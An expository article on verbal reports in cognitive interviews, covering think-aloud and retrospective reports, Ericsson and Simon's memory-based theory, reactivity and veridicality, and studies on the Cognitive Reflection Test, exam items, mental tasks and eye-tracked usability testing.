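# Thinking aloud, reporting afterwards and answering probes: verbal reports in cognitive interviews

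## What verbal reports are and what they can contain

A verbal report is a person's account, in words, of their own thinking. Psychologists collect these reports to study how people solve problems, survey designers use them to find out how respondents interpret a question, and test developers use them to see how people arrive at their answers. Much of this work happens in a cognitive interview, a one-to-one session in which a person answers draft questions and reports how they understood and answered them. The "cognitive interview" that police use with eyewitnesses is a different method.

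A concurrent report, or think-aloud, is what a person says while solving an item, after being told to voice their thoughts and not to explain them. A retrospective report is what the person says about their thinking after answering. An interviewer may also use probes, which are questions about the item or the answer.

### Why the route to an answer matters

A test score records a person's answer but not the response process, the mental steps that lead from reading an item to answering it. This matters because people can reach a right answer in a way that the test's developers never had in mind. In one item from the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of ten short puzzles that Sirota and colleagues published in 2021, you are running a race, you pass the runner in second place, and you have to say what place you are in now. Many people think at once of "first", but the right answer is "second",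 because you have taken the place of the runner you passed. The usual interpretation is that people who answer "second" stopped to reflect and people who answer "first" did not.

Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, checked that interpretation by having people think aloud over all ten puzzles, 47 of them in person at an American university and 102 online. Raters listened for signs of reflection, meaning that the person reconsidered a first response or voiced a reason for or against any response. Among the right answers, 19.8% in the first study and 31.5% in the second came without such signs. Some of these may have come from memory. In about 27% of the university recordings, the person mentioned having met at least one of the puzzles before, and these people gave more right answers than the rest by over one standard deviation. About a quarter of the tempting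 wrong answers came after some reflection. For example, one person wondered aloud whether the runner question was a trick but still answered "first".

A developer who claims that a test measures reasoning needs evidence that people reason when they take it. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a set of slide notes from the US National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), gives the example of a test of higher-level thinking, whose developers would have to show that people are doing more than recalling something. Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023), in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, connect this requirement with the validity theorist Samuel Messick, who in 1995 asked developers to go beyond expert judgement of an item's content and gather empirical evidence that people actually use the processes in question.

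In the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education list response processes as one of five sources of validity evidence, along with test content, internal structure, relations to other variables and the consequences of testing. They also acknowledge, in a passage Bostic (2021) quotes in *Think Alouds*, that a test may aim to measure only whether people solve a problem correctly, and that a mathematical problem may have several routes to the correct solution.

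Test developers have been slow to collect evidence on response processes. *Using Evidence from Task-Based Interviews for Development and Validation of Classroom Assessments* (Ketterlin-Geller, Haider and McMurrer, 2024) cites a 2008 count by Cizek and colleagues, made when the 1999 edition of the Standards was in force. Of 283 test reviews in a standard reference yearbook, 1.8% reported any such data.

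### What passes through short-term memory

The rates that Byrd and colleagues found depend on the assumption that people who voice no second thoughts had none. A person who says only "2nd" counts as unreflective, but may have had second thoughts without voicing them. Judging such a case requires a theory of what verbal reports can contain. The most influential one comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (*Psychological Review*, 1980). Their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993) treated the subject at length and updated the model. Charness counted more than 14,000 citations of the book on Google Scholar.

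When the article appeared, many psychologists still regarded verbal reports as a form of introspection that could suggest ideas but was worthless for testing them. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that experimenters were inconsistent, because they accepted without question the solutions subjects announced but distrusted what the same subjects said while working them out. The two proposed treating everything subjects said as data, like reaction times or eye movements. They did not assume that people describe their thinking accurately. They wanted a theory of how people produce verbal reports, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of how the balance works.

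Their theory uses a view of memory that most psychologists of the time shared. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to and has room for only a few familiar units, perhaps four. Long-term memory is large and lasting but slow; Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing one new unit there takes eight to ten seconds. As new information comes in, older information drops out of short-term memory, and only part of it has reached long-term memory by then. So a person can report what they are attending to now and, later, whatever part of it they can still retrieve. They cannot report a step that never entered short-term memory, however the interviewer asks.

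Some calculations leave more to report than others. An adult who adds 3 and 4 has only the two digits, the plus sign and the 7 in short-term memory, having retrieved the sum from long-term memory instead of working it out. Multiplying 17 by 45 mentally puts more in short-term memory: the 7 that one multiplies by first, the 3 to carry, the intermediate product 315, then the 1 and the addition, and finally 765. Even then, the smallest steps a person can report take a second or two. Ericsson and Simon expected that no one could report how they retrieved a fact or recognised a digit, since recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves only its result in short-term memory.

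With practice, people become unable to report some of the steps in a task. Ericsson and Simon compared a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which typically runs about ten times faster than an uncompiled one but no longer makes its intermediate results available. An expert may therefore have less to report than a novice on the same task. Ketterlin-Geller and colleagues relay the advice to use moderately difficult tasks, which fits this account, because very easy tasks run automatically and very hard ones overload memory.

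Ericsson and Simon named three causes of gaps in a report. First, a step may never reach short-term memory, as just described. They cite a 1910 study in which Ruger's subjects could solve a mechanical puzzle several times and still give only a sketchy account of how they did it. Second, the person may have a thought but not voice it. This tends to happen when the task is hard, so people fall silent at the points an interviewer would most like to hear about. Third, the question may come too late, when the thought has left short-term memory and the person cannot retrieve it from long-term memory.

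A bare "2nd" in answer to the runner question is therefore ambiguous. It is a complete report if the person recognised the puzzle, perhaps from TikTok, and had no other thoughts to report. But someone who thought "first" for half a second and then corrected it may also say only "2nd".

### Three levels of verbalization

Even a thought in short-term memory may need some work before a person can say it. Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization according to what that work involves.

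At Level 1 the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it aloud, like someone who mutters "three hundred and fifteen" while multiplying. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this speech neither changes nor slows the thinking. They cite a 1966 experiment on mental multiplication by Dansereau and Gregg, which had only one subject and found that talking made no reliable difference to speed.

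At Level 2 the thought exists in another form, such as an image, and the person has to find words for it. This takes time, so Ericsson and Simon expected people to work more slowly and perhaps report incompletely, but to follow the same course of thought. Their main example is Karpf's 1973 experiment. He showed people slides with pairs of letters that differed in size, colour, border and other features, and they had to find out which feature counted. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer.

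At Level 3 the person must do something extra with the thought, or produce a new one, to meet the request. Drivers told to call out every traffic hazard have to check each thing they notice against that instruction, and people asked for reasons have to come up with them. In 1962 Gagné and Smith had some people state a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. Those people needed fewer moves on the practice puzzles than those who did not have to give reasons, and afterwards did much better on a harder one, apparently because the instruction had made them plan.

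The distinction that matters in an interview is between Level 2 and Level 3, and it explains the odd wording of think-aloud instructions. Byrd and colleagues told people to say everything they were thinking, without planning or explaining their words, and to act as if they were alone in the room.

This line is hard to draw because a request counts as Level 3 if it calls for something the person would not otherwise have attended to, and what the person attends to is usually what the researcher wants to learn. When Brehmer had people describe the rule behind their predictions in 1974, their performance did not change. Ericsson and Simon suggested that these people had most likely been thinking of the rule anyway. That may well be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and with enough such explanations the theory could explain almost any result. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged this,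 calling their project "something of a bootstrap operation", and granted that the systematic evidence was still modest. The theory is strongest when researchers can say in advance what a task requires people to keep in mind, as with long multiplication, and a good deal weaker for a puzzle that some people solve by picturing a race and others by remembering the answer.

### Two separate ways to fail

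Veridicality is how well a report matches the process it describes. A report can be inaccurate through omission, when the person leaves out steps, or fabrication, when the person describes steps that did not happen. Reactivity is a change in the process or its result caused by having to report on it. Ericsson and Simon distinguished the two because if talking changes how people think, even an accurate report misrepresents how they think when they are not reporting.

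Suppose an interviewer asks someone to justify each step while answering the runner question. The person starts to justify "first", notices that the leader is still in front, and answers "second". The report may be accurate, or veridical, but the procedure is reactive, because this person would have written "first" if working silently. Someone else might remember the answer from TikTok, write "second", and afterwards tell the interviewer that they pictured the runners in a line. The request came too late to affect the answer, so it was not reactive for this item, but the account is a fabrication. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that such accounts are common, and that people who explain their own behaviour afterwards often do no better than an observer would.

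Reactivity and lack of veridicality call for different checks. To check for reactivity, a researcher can compare people who report with people who work in silence. Equal scores suggest that reporting didn't change the result, but they don't show that the reports are true, because people could talk without affecting their score and still leave out half of what they thought. To test veridicality, the researcher needs another trace of the process, such as the moves a person made, the time they took or where they looked.

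### One item, four records

A person might read the runner question, think of "first", catch the mistake and answer "second". An interviewer could, for example, ask the person to restate the question in their own words (a paraphrase probe) or ask how confident they are.

| Request | When it comes | What the record might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent report | During the solving | "Pass the second one, so first. No, hang on, someone's still ahead. Second." |
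| Retrospective report | After the answer | "I nearly said first, but then I pictured the race and saw it was second." |
| Paraphrase probe | After the answer | "I overtake whoever is running second, and you want to know my position after that." |
| Confidence question | After the answer | "About 90% sure." |

*Invented illustration; no real person gave these replies.*

The picture of the race appears only in the retrospective report. The person may have had it at the time but not found words for it, in which case the concurrent report left it out. Or they may have added it later, because picturing the race is a sensible way to solve the puzzle and so a natural thing to say one did. The two reports alone do not show which happened. The paraphrase shows that the person understood the question, but not what happened when they changed "first" to "second". The 90% figure is the person's confidence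 in the answer, however they reached it.

### Problem solving and comprehension

Each request brings out something different, so the choice among them depends on what the developer wants to know. Leighton (2017), in *Using Think-Aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs in Educational Research*, distinguishes think-aloud interviews, which suit the study of problem solving, from cognitive laboratory interviews, which suit the study of comprehension. Leighton and Lehman (2020), in *Digital Module 12*, teach the same distinction to measurement specialists and add that different probes tap different kinds of cognition.

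Ketterlin-Geller and colleagues applied Leighton's distinction between comprehension interviews and think-aloud interviews when developing a mathematics assessment for children from kindergarten to second grade. They first held 64 comprehension interviews with 32 children to find out how children understand relations between numbers, and so to define what the test should measure. They then held 106 think-aloud interviews with 14 children to see what thinking the draft items prompted. The two procedures overlapped more than their names suggest. After a child had finished an item in a think-aloud interview, the interviewer could ask comprehension questions, such as what the child was supposed to do or whether any words were hard to understand. Leighton's distinction seems to fit the purpose of an interview better than everything that happens in it.

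Researchers also use the names differently. Ketterlin-Geller and colleagues say "cognitive interview" for what Leighton calls a cognitive laboratory interview. Arieli-Attali and colleagues use "cognitive lab" as a general term for four techniques: uninterrupted thinking aloud, thinking aloud with questions in between, questioning afterwards (or having people think aloud over a recording of their own work), and tests of software. They hold that only uninterrupted thinking aloud can trace authentic thought processes, and only to a certain extent. A developer who reads that a test went through "cognitive labs" therefore still has to find out whether people thought aloud without interruption.

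The runner question shows why a developer may need both kinds of interview. One person answers "first" because they think the question is about passing the leader. Another reads it correctly but makes a mistake working out the new order. Both get the same score, and their think-aloud records are also the same if each says only "first". The developer should reword the question if most wrong answers come from the misreading, but the item is working as intended if they come from the reasoning.

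## Thinking aloud while solving

To find out whether people misread the runner question or make a mistake solving it, a developer has to hear them while they work. Most details of the think-aloud procedure are meant to get people to voice the thoughts they would have had anyway, without prompting new ones.

### How a session runs

*Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models* (Wang, 2011) reproduces the script of a think-aloud session word for word. Two graduate students interviewed 71 Grade 12 students in Alberta, one at a time in a quiet room at their school, as the students solved 15 multiple-choice items from the province's final mathematics exam. The interviewers read the instructions from the script so that every student heard the same words. Students had to talk constantly, saying everything they thought from the moment they saw a question until they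 gave an answer. As in the study by Byrd and colleagues, they had to act as if alone in the room, without planning or explaining their words.

Students start talking when they first see the question so that the record covers their reading of it, where a misunderstanding would show. They are told not to explain, which keeps them from producing reasons they had not thought of. They pretend to be alone so that they don't tidy up their account for a listener, but this also makes the record harder to understand. Ericsson and Simon cite Werner and Kaplan, who showed in 1963 that people who describe something non-verbal for their own use choose compact phrases full of private references. Making the description clear to someone else takes extra thought. So a student who mutters "no, the other one" may be following the instruction correctly.

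Next comes a warm-up task, which in Alberta was to multiply 24 by 36. Long multiplication works well because it takes several steps and people can put most of them into words, such as "four thirty-sixes, 144, twenty of them, 720, so 864". Byrd and colleagues used a simpler warm-up, in which people read out a sentence and then a random number that let the researchers match each recording to the typed answers. Reading aloud gets people used to hearing their own voice, but it doesn't give them practice in voicing their thoughts, which may have made some of the records in that study shorter. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomised trial in golf, supports the traditional warm-up that Ericsson and Simon recommended, though participants found the training clearer when it included examples from their own task.

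Once the person starts on the real items, the interviewer says almost nothing. For *The Effects of Cognitive Ability, Motivation and Perception of Interview*, Lutsyk (2019) interviewed 66 undergraduates about four mathematics items. She said "Please, keep talking" after ten seconds of silence and "Please, speak louder" to anyone who spoke too softly, and she answered no questions about how to solve the items. Conrad, Blair and Tracy write in *Verbal Reports Are Data!* that the interviewer's whole job in a pure think-aloud is to present the problem and remind people to talk when they fall silent. The reminder has to be neutral, because "What are you trying to do now?" would make the person formulate a goal and "Are you sure?" would hint at a mistake. The job is so small that Byrd and colleagues gave it to an online survey platform in their second study.

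The interviewer records the session so that others can rate it later. In the Alberta study, two raters listened to all 71 interviews without knowing which version of the interview each student had received. The study lost two students at this stage because one mumbled throughout and a fire alarm interrupted the other's interview. An audio recording misses whatever a student writes down or points at, so researchers also need to keep the answer sheets.

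The Alberta script worked against its own purpose by telling students in advance that after each item they would have to say how they remembered solving it. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may change how they work on later items to give the experimenter the requested information. A student who expects fifteen such requests might start to memorise steps along the way.

### "Say what you are thinking" and "explain why"

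A student who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 says mostly numbers. If the interviewer asks for an explanation, the student might say, "I split the 24 into 20 and 4 because 20 is easy to multiply by." This could be what the student thought, but a practised student may split the number without considering a reason and then have to find one to satisfy the interviewer. That makes the request for an explanation Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's terms.

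Thinking aloud therefore gives an incomplete record of what the student attended to, while an explanation shows whether the student can justify the method, which a teacher may well want to know. But a developer who treats an explanation as such a record may credit the student with reasoning that only the request to explain brought about.

Having to give reasons can also change the result. It helped people solve the Tower of Hanoi, but it can worsen judgments of taste. Conrad and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which some people wrote down reasons for their preferences before rating brands of strawberry jam, and others only rated the jams. The ratings of people who gave no reasons agreed closely with experts' ratings, while the ratings of people who gave reasons agreed little with them.

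Most of the evidence on reactivity supports the distinction between the two instructions. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best covered 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported during a task with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). Requests to describe or explain raised performance, and every kind of reporting tended to make people slower. Byrd and colleagues also detected no difference in score between the 47 people who thought aloud in their first study and the silent group, although groups of that size give only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. An average of zero can also result from effects in opposite directions, and the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites evidence that reactivity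 may depend on the task. Fox and Charness (2009), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a short form of Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns, while Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found that it made mental arithmetic less accurate. A developer with unusual items or test-takers would do well to include a silent comparison group.

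### What the record leaves out

Even when talking leaves the thinking unchanged, the record has gaps, because some steps leave nothing to report. In an example from Conrad and colleagues, a survey interviewer asks a woman whether she has ever had an allergic reaction to any medication. She already knows that she has not, so the answer comes to mind automatically and she has nothing else to report. If she took "allergic reaction" to mean only a rash, say, the record would not show it. Conrad and colleagues stress that a process people cannot report may still have problems, and that the researcher has no data about it.

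People say more when the material is difficult. Lutsyk cites an example from *Protocol Analysis*, in which people who thought aloud over easy texts read them out and added nothing. With difficult, badly written texts, they slowed down and said things that were not on the page. Practice during the session could have a similar effect to easy material, so a developer who gives people ten items of the same type should expect them to say less towards the end.

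Think-aloud reports have gaps where people think in images, because putting images into words competes with solving the problem, and Ericsson and Simon expect the solving to take priority. Conrad and colleagues advise against thinking aloud when people have to interpret a map or diagram, because putting it into words could interfere with the task. This seriously limits the method for developers of geometry items, who often want to know whether students use the diagram.

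People can also say only one thought at a time. Some of the Alberta items required several pieces of knowledge at once, and Wang suggests that students left some of this knowledge out when they talked. Wang therefore recommends items that people can solve one step at a time. But a test made up only of such items might miss much of what its developers want to measure.

Silences are the hardest gaps to interpret. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, a 2021 study, a long silence can mean either that the task takes up all the person's attention or that the person is doing it automatically. The recording sounds the same in both cases, but the difficulty of the item and what the person says next can help distinguish them.

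A reminder to keep talking recovers little of what a person thought while silent. If each reportable step takes a second or two, ten seconds of silence could contain five or more steps. If the person is struggling, the reminder also comes when they have the least attention to spare. Conrad and colleagues prefer to let the person finish and then ask about the pause, while the thought may still be in working memory.

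### Voiced reflection on the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test

These gaps affect how to read the results of Byrd and colleagues, who had to judge from people's words whether they had reflected. For the first study, they recruited 99 people in public spaces on a university campus, one short of their target because the pandemic closed the campus. They randomly assigned people to think aloud or work in silence, and everyone typed answers to the same ten puzzles in the same order. In the second study, people recorded themselves online, and there was no silent group.

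Two student raters who did not know the hypotheses, and then Byrd, listened to the recordings from the first study before learning each person's final answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed moderately on the signs of reflection, with 0.59 for whether the person had reconsidered a first response and 0.43 for whether the person had voiced a reason. They agreed much better (0.82) on whether the person mentioned having seen the puzzles before. Only Byrd rated the second study.

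The raters found voiced reflection before 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers in the first study and 24.2% in the second, and none before roughly a fifth to a third of the right answers. Because the raters could not count reflection that people kept to themselves, the share of right answers given without reflection is probably lower than the recordings suggest, and the share of wrong answers given after reflection is probably higher. The results are therefore better evidence that reflection can fail than that people can answer correctly without it.

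Byrd and colleagues conclude that the verbal test fits the standard interpretation better than the older mathematical version does. In an earlier think-aloud study of the mathematical version, people who answered correctly had started with the right answer 77% of the time, and people who gave the tempting wrong answer had reflected on their first response 39% of the time. The comparison seems fair for wrong answers but is less exact for right ones, because a person can start with the right answer and still give a reason for it, which Byrd and colleagues would count as reflection.

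They also asked people after each puzzle whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. In the first study, people said it had for about six of the ten puzzles on average, and those who gave right answers were very unlikely to say so. Much of the reflection behind the right answers therefore probably consisted of giving reasons rather than correcting a first impulse, as in "First. No, second." People may have learned from the question that each puzzle contained a trap, but scores did not seem to improve over the ten puzzles, so this seems to have had little effect on their answers.

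### Item difficulty and the interviewer

The puzzles were not graded, whereas the students in Alberta answered real exam items in front of a stranger. The project behind Wang's thesis tested whether the interviewer's apparent expertise mattered. Interviewers told some students that their area of expertise was mathematics, told others that it was not, and did not mention it to the remaining students. Students were randomly assigned to one of these three versions, and the script was otherwise identical.

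Leighton, who led the project and supervised the thesis, published an analysis in 2013. The thesis and the article come from the same research grant, and Wang describes the thesis as part of Leighton's larger study, so they almost certainly draw on the same interviews and count as one experiment. According to Lutsyk's summary of the article, students gave fewer right answers when the interviewer claimed expertise, and the methods they described afterwards also changed. They were not measurably more nervous, either during the interview or on an anxiety questionnaire after it. The finding is about reactivity, because it concerns the accuracy of the students' answers and not of their reports. It matters in practice because subject specialists often interview students about draft items.

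The two analyses disagree about the effect of item difficulty. Leighton concluded that items that are too easy or too difficult may make the reported processes less consistent. Wang compared what each student said while solving an item with what the student recalled straight afterwards, and found that neither the item's difficulty nor the interviewer's claimed expertise affected how well the two reports matched. The analyses may differ because Wang looked only at whether the two reports agreed, while the larger study also looked at how advanced a method each report showed. The question is hard to settle in any case, because every student did the five easy items first and the five hard ones last, and so had practised thinking aloud on ten items before reaching the hard ones.

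Two test developers had written out the methods they expected moderate and strong students to use on each item, and the raters assigned every report to one of these methods or to none. On the strictest measure, more than half the students gave matching reports on 13 of the 15 items. But this measure also counted a match when neither of a student's reports fitted an expected method. This was true of 45% of students on the last item, which only 17 of 69 got right. Some of them were guessing or had no idea what to do. Others may have solved the item in a way that neither developer had foreseen, and developers hold these interviews partly to discover such methods.

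Stronger students gave more consistent reports on three of Wang's four measures. Wang suggests that talking while solving may take up more of a weaker student's attention. Only two of the 33 students in the lower half showed fewer of the expected methods when recalling an item than when solving it. All 71 students were on a university-track course, and their teachers had picked them for their ability to put their thinking into words, so a more typical class would probably show larger gaps.

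Interviewers can also affect results in less obvious ways than by claiming expertise. Wang cites a 1990 study by Norris in which male and female students did equally well with one interviewer, but male students did significantly better than female students with the other. Lutsyk removed this source of variation by doing all 66 interviews herself, and looked at differences between the people she interviewed. About 80% of them reported at least mild anxiety about thinking aloud, though only 6% said they were uncomfortable with it.

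Lutsyk found no detectable relation between the number of right answers and anxiety, motivation or cognitive ability, which was estimated from self-portraits. Students who felt more comfortable did better, as did those who reported more constructive behaviour after making a mistake (a correlation of 0.28). These results don't show that discomfort with thinking aloud lowered scores, because the study had no group that solved the items silently. Students also rated their comfort after solving the items, so struggling with them may have made some students less comfortable.

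## Reporting after solving: memory, cues and delay

An interviewer who worries that talking will disturb people can let them solve the item in silence and ask about it once they have answered. But people then have to remember what they thought, and they may have forgotten some of it.

### What is left after the answer

Suppose you add 347, 285 and 196 in your head, one column at a time from the right. The right-hand column gives 18, so you keep the 8 and carry 1. The middle column gives 22 and the left-hand column 8, so the answer is 828. By then your short-term memory holds the answer and perhaps the last carry, but later sums have pushed out the 18. Little of the rest will have reached long-term memory, because storing each unit there takes eight to ten seconds and an addition that takes fifteen seconds leaves time for only one or two. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend taking a retrospective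 report immediately, while part of the process is still in short-term memory.

How much more you can report depends on the cue, which is whatever the interviewer shows you to help you remember. Seeing the answer, 828, probably won't bring back much. Seeing the three numbers you added may bring back more, but it also lets you do the sum again. You can then say "seven and five is twelve, and six is eighteen, carry the one" without remembering any of it, and you may not notice that you are calculating rather than recalling.

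An account produced this way will often be accurate, because most people add columns in much the same way each time. It is most likely to be wrong when the person made a mistake along the way, which is when the developer most needs it. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 and answered 818 may well remember to carry it the second time, and will then describe a correct method for a wrong answer. Similarly, someone who now knows that the answer to the runner question is "second" can explain why without thinking of "first" again, so the report omits the false start.

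The Alberta students solved each exam item aloud and then recalled how they had done it, so they could repeat what they remembered saying. This may explain some of the agreement Wang found between the two reports. Students who had worked in silence might have given reports that matched their earlier thinking less closely.

### What each cue brought back in four tasks

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared three cues with one another and with thinking aloud. They paid 24 students to work on four tasks. In mental addition, students added three three-digit numbers, column by column from the right. In anagrams, they rearranged five letters such as GORRI into a word ("rigor"). In the gambles task, they said which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, such as a 32% chance of winning $6.90 or a 54% chance of winning $4.30. This takes two multiplications,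 which give $2.21 and $2.32. In Raven's matrices, they picked the missing figure in a three-by-three pattern.

Every student did all four tasks, each under a different condition. Each task had ten practice problems followed by 45 test problems. In one condition students worked silently and reported nothing, and in another they thought aloud. In the retrospective conditions they solved each problem silently and began their report as soon as they pressed the button to end the trial. The cue for the report was their own answer, the original problem, or the problem overlaid with a replay of their eye movements. One judge counted and classified the statements in 448 reports, and a second judge checked a tenth of them.

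| Task | Thinking aloud | Answer as cue | Problem as cue | Problem and gaze replay as cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | about 5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Raven's matrices | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

*Average number of statements per report in the experiment by Russo and colleagues.*

In this experiment, the reports cued by the answer come closest to measuring what students left out, because students who saw only their answer had little from which to rebuild the solution. On every task, they said less than the students who thought aloud. They said 74% less on Raven's matrices and 25% less on addition, even though they started to report within moments of finishing.

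Students also lost more of the low-level steps early in a solution than of the high-level steps close to the answer. On the addition problems, they made 82% fewer statements about the early steps but only 30% fewer about the late ones. On the gambles, they made 52% fewer about the early steps and no fewer about the late ones. Russo and colleagues had expected this difference, because one small sum is easily confused with another, while a conclusion is more distinctive. On anagrams and Raven's matrices, where people search among many possibilities, students lost most of both kinds. A developer who relies on such reports for a mathematics item will therefore hear more about how people finished than about how they began, which is when people misread questions.

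Reports taken afterwards also leave out most of what students saw. While thinking aloud over Raven's matrices, students described something in the figures about seven times per problem. Afterwards they did so about once, whichever cue they had, even when a gaze replay showed them where they had looked. A report taken afterwards is therefore unlikely to show a developer whether students noticed a label on a diagram, unless the interviewer asks about the label.

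### Remembering the sum or doing it again

Students who saw the original problem said more on every task than students who saw only their answer. On addition they made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from students who thought aloud. The article's text lists this 32% change as a decrease, but its table shows an increase. An increase fits the researchers' argument better, because they expected people to rebuild their solutions most easily in tasks with a fixed method, and addition has the most fixed method of the four. About half of the extra statements were about low-level steps, which students forgot most when they saw only the answer. Nobody can repeat the search for an anagram's solution once they know that the word is "rigor", and on that task students who saw the problem made only half as many statements as students who thought aloud.

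Russo and colleagues conclude that interviewers should avoid showing people the original problem, especially when it has a standard solution method. This advice is awkward for test developers because interviewers normally leave the item in view.

The extra statements needn't be false, though. Students who thought aloud made ten statements during an addition that took about 16 seconds. At a second or two for each reportable step, they could hardly have said more. Students who reported afterwards had no such limit, so some of their additional statements may describe steps that everyone took but only they had time to mention. They are unlikely to have remembered all 13 or so steps they reported, given how little a person can store in fifteen seconds. They probably redid part of the sum and described steps most of which they had taken the first time.

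Such a report can be more complete than a think-aloud record even if it is not a memory of how the student solved the problem. Some of its steps may be made up, and a reader cannot tell which from the report. This may do no harm for an addition with a right answer, but when students can solve an item in several ways, the method a student finds on the second attempt may not be the one they used on the first.

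On every task except Raven's matrices, students who saw the gaze replay said more than those who thought aloud. Russo and colleagues advise readers to treat the replay reports sceptically, because they had mistakenly asked students to "explain why you looked where you looked", a Level 3 request. On anagrams, students who saw the replay made nearly five statements per problem about steps close to the solution, compared with nearly three from those who thought aloud. The replay may have reminded students of ideas they had not voiced, or the request for reasons may have led them to supply some.

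### Thinking aloud as an imperfect standard

All these comparisons use the think-aloud record as the standard, but thinking aloud itself changed students' accuracy. Compared with working in silence, it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on addition and raised it by 20 on the gambles. Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that students took fewer shortcuts with the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes, and that talking used up attention they needed for the addition. If so, students who solved the gambles silently may have had fewer steps to report, and part of what looks like forgetting would be a difference in how they worked.

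The students' performance also changed when they worked in silence. The researchers found a significant change in accuracy or speed in eight of the twelve combinations of a task and a way of reporting in which students reported only afterwards, compared with three of the four in which they thought aloud. The students knew that they would have to report, and Russo and colleagues think that some of them may have memorised a few steps to have something to say, as the Alberta students may also have done. A developer who wants an undisturbed solution would have to keep the request for a report secret until the person has finished, and can do that only once per person.

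The groups were also very small. Half of the students were cued with their answer and the other half with the problem, and each student got that cue on only one task. Three students therefore supplied all the problem-cued reports on addition, and six others thought aloud while adding. The statistical test on the number of statements did not account for which student gave each report, so one or two talkative students could have produced much of the rise from 10.1 to 13.3. The fall from 17.7 to 4.6 on Raven's matrices is much harder to explain this way.

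### Checking reports against eye movements

Researchers can use eye movements to check what people say they looked at. Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006) did this for retrospective reports in a usability test, in which people try out software so that its designers can find the faults. Participants did simple and complex tasks, then thought aloud while watching a recording of the screen that showed their clicks. The researchers compared what participants said they had looked at with where their eyes had been. According to Willis and McDonald (2016), in *Retrospective protocols in usability testing*, only 3% of the reports in that study were inaccurate.

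This is good evidence that people rarely invent what they looked at, at least while they watch a recording. But the recording made some mistakes unlikely, because it showed people what they had clicked, and people nearly always look at what they click. Eye tracking also can't distinguish remembered reasons from invented ones. It can show that someone looked at a menu, but not that they were hoping to find the opening hours there.

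Guan and colleagues found that people left things out far more often than they made things up. According to *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, people failed to mention 47% of the elements they had looked at. They may have forgotten these elements or not thought them worth mentioning, and eye movements cannot show which. The same article describes an experiment by Johansen and Hansen (2006) that avoids part of this problem, because people did not have to decide what was worth saying. Instead, they tried to repeat their own eye movements straight after finding some information on a web page. They were correct about 70% of the time, but accuracy varied by type of element, with 77% of photos recalled and only 34% of logos.

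In the article's own experiments, people saw the home pages of well-known websites for seven seconds each. They then saw the same pages again with two elements outlined in red and were asked whether they had noticed them. People had looked at the elements they said they had definitely noticed for an average of 510 milliseconds, but they had also looked for about 200 milliseconds at those they said they had definitely not noticed. A student who answers "no" to "Did you see the key under the chart?" may therefore still have looked at the key without taking it in.

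People may also be unaware of where their eyes are going. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018), in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, used a task in which irrelevant objects suddenly appear on the screen and people tend to look at them. In one experiment, people reported only about a quarter of these errors. A gaze replay therefore shows people some eye movements that they never noticed making. If an interviewer asks about one of those, they have no thought to retrieve and can only guess. The faulty instruction in the experiment by Russo and colleagues asked for this kind of guess.

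Studies of usability testing disagree on whether the replay is worth having. In *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing*, 24 people used two charity websites and then commented on recordings of their own sessions, one with their eye movements marked on the screen and one without. On the two websites, 45% and 49% of the problems were found only with the eye movements, and 27% and 25% only without them. People said the eye movements helped them remember what they had looked at, since the mouse was often somewhere else. But the moving marker could also distract them, and they fell silent for longer.

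Those percentages measure more than memory, because the evaluators also looked for problems by watching the recordings and may have spotted some of the additional problems from the eye movements without anyone mentioning them. Of the earlier studies that the article reviews, Eger and colleagues (2007) found more problems with a gaze replay than with other methods, while Elling and colleagues (2011) found no difference from an ordinary video. Olsen and colleagues (2010) found that people said almost twice as many words with the replay as with video, but the number of problems was about the same. None of these counts shows whether the reports were true, and people might well say more without remembering more if they simply describe what the marker is doing.

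### Waiting minutes or days

Interviewers often prefer to let people finish a whole set of items before asking about any of them, because this is quicker and doesn't interrupt the work. Willis and McDonald tested how this delay affects reports by asking 24 people to look up information on two museum websites, with six tasks on each. People worked in silence, then watched a video of their session and said what they had been thinking as they worked. They did this after each task on one website and after all six on the other. When they reported at the end, they had spent around ten minutes on other tasks since finishing the first one.

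People said about as much in total whether they reported after each task or at the end, but after each task they gave more explanations of their actions (a median of 12.5 per person, against 8.5 at the end), more descriptions of the steps they took (19.5 against 16.5) and more accounts of what they had expected to find (6 against 4). They also rated the reports they gave after each task as more accurate. Fifteen said they had caught themselves generalising across the tasks when reporting at the end, and one could not remember where one question finished and the next began.

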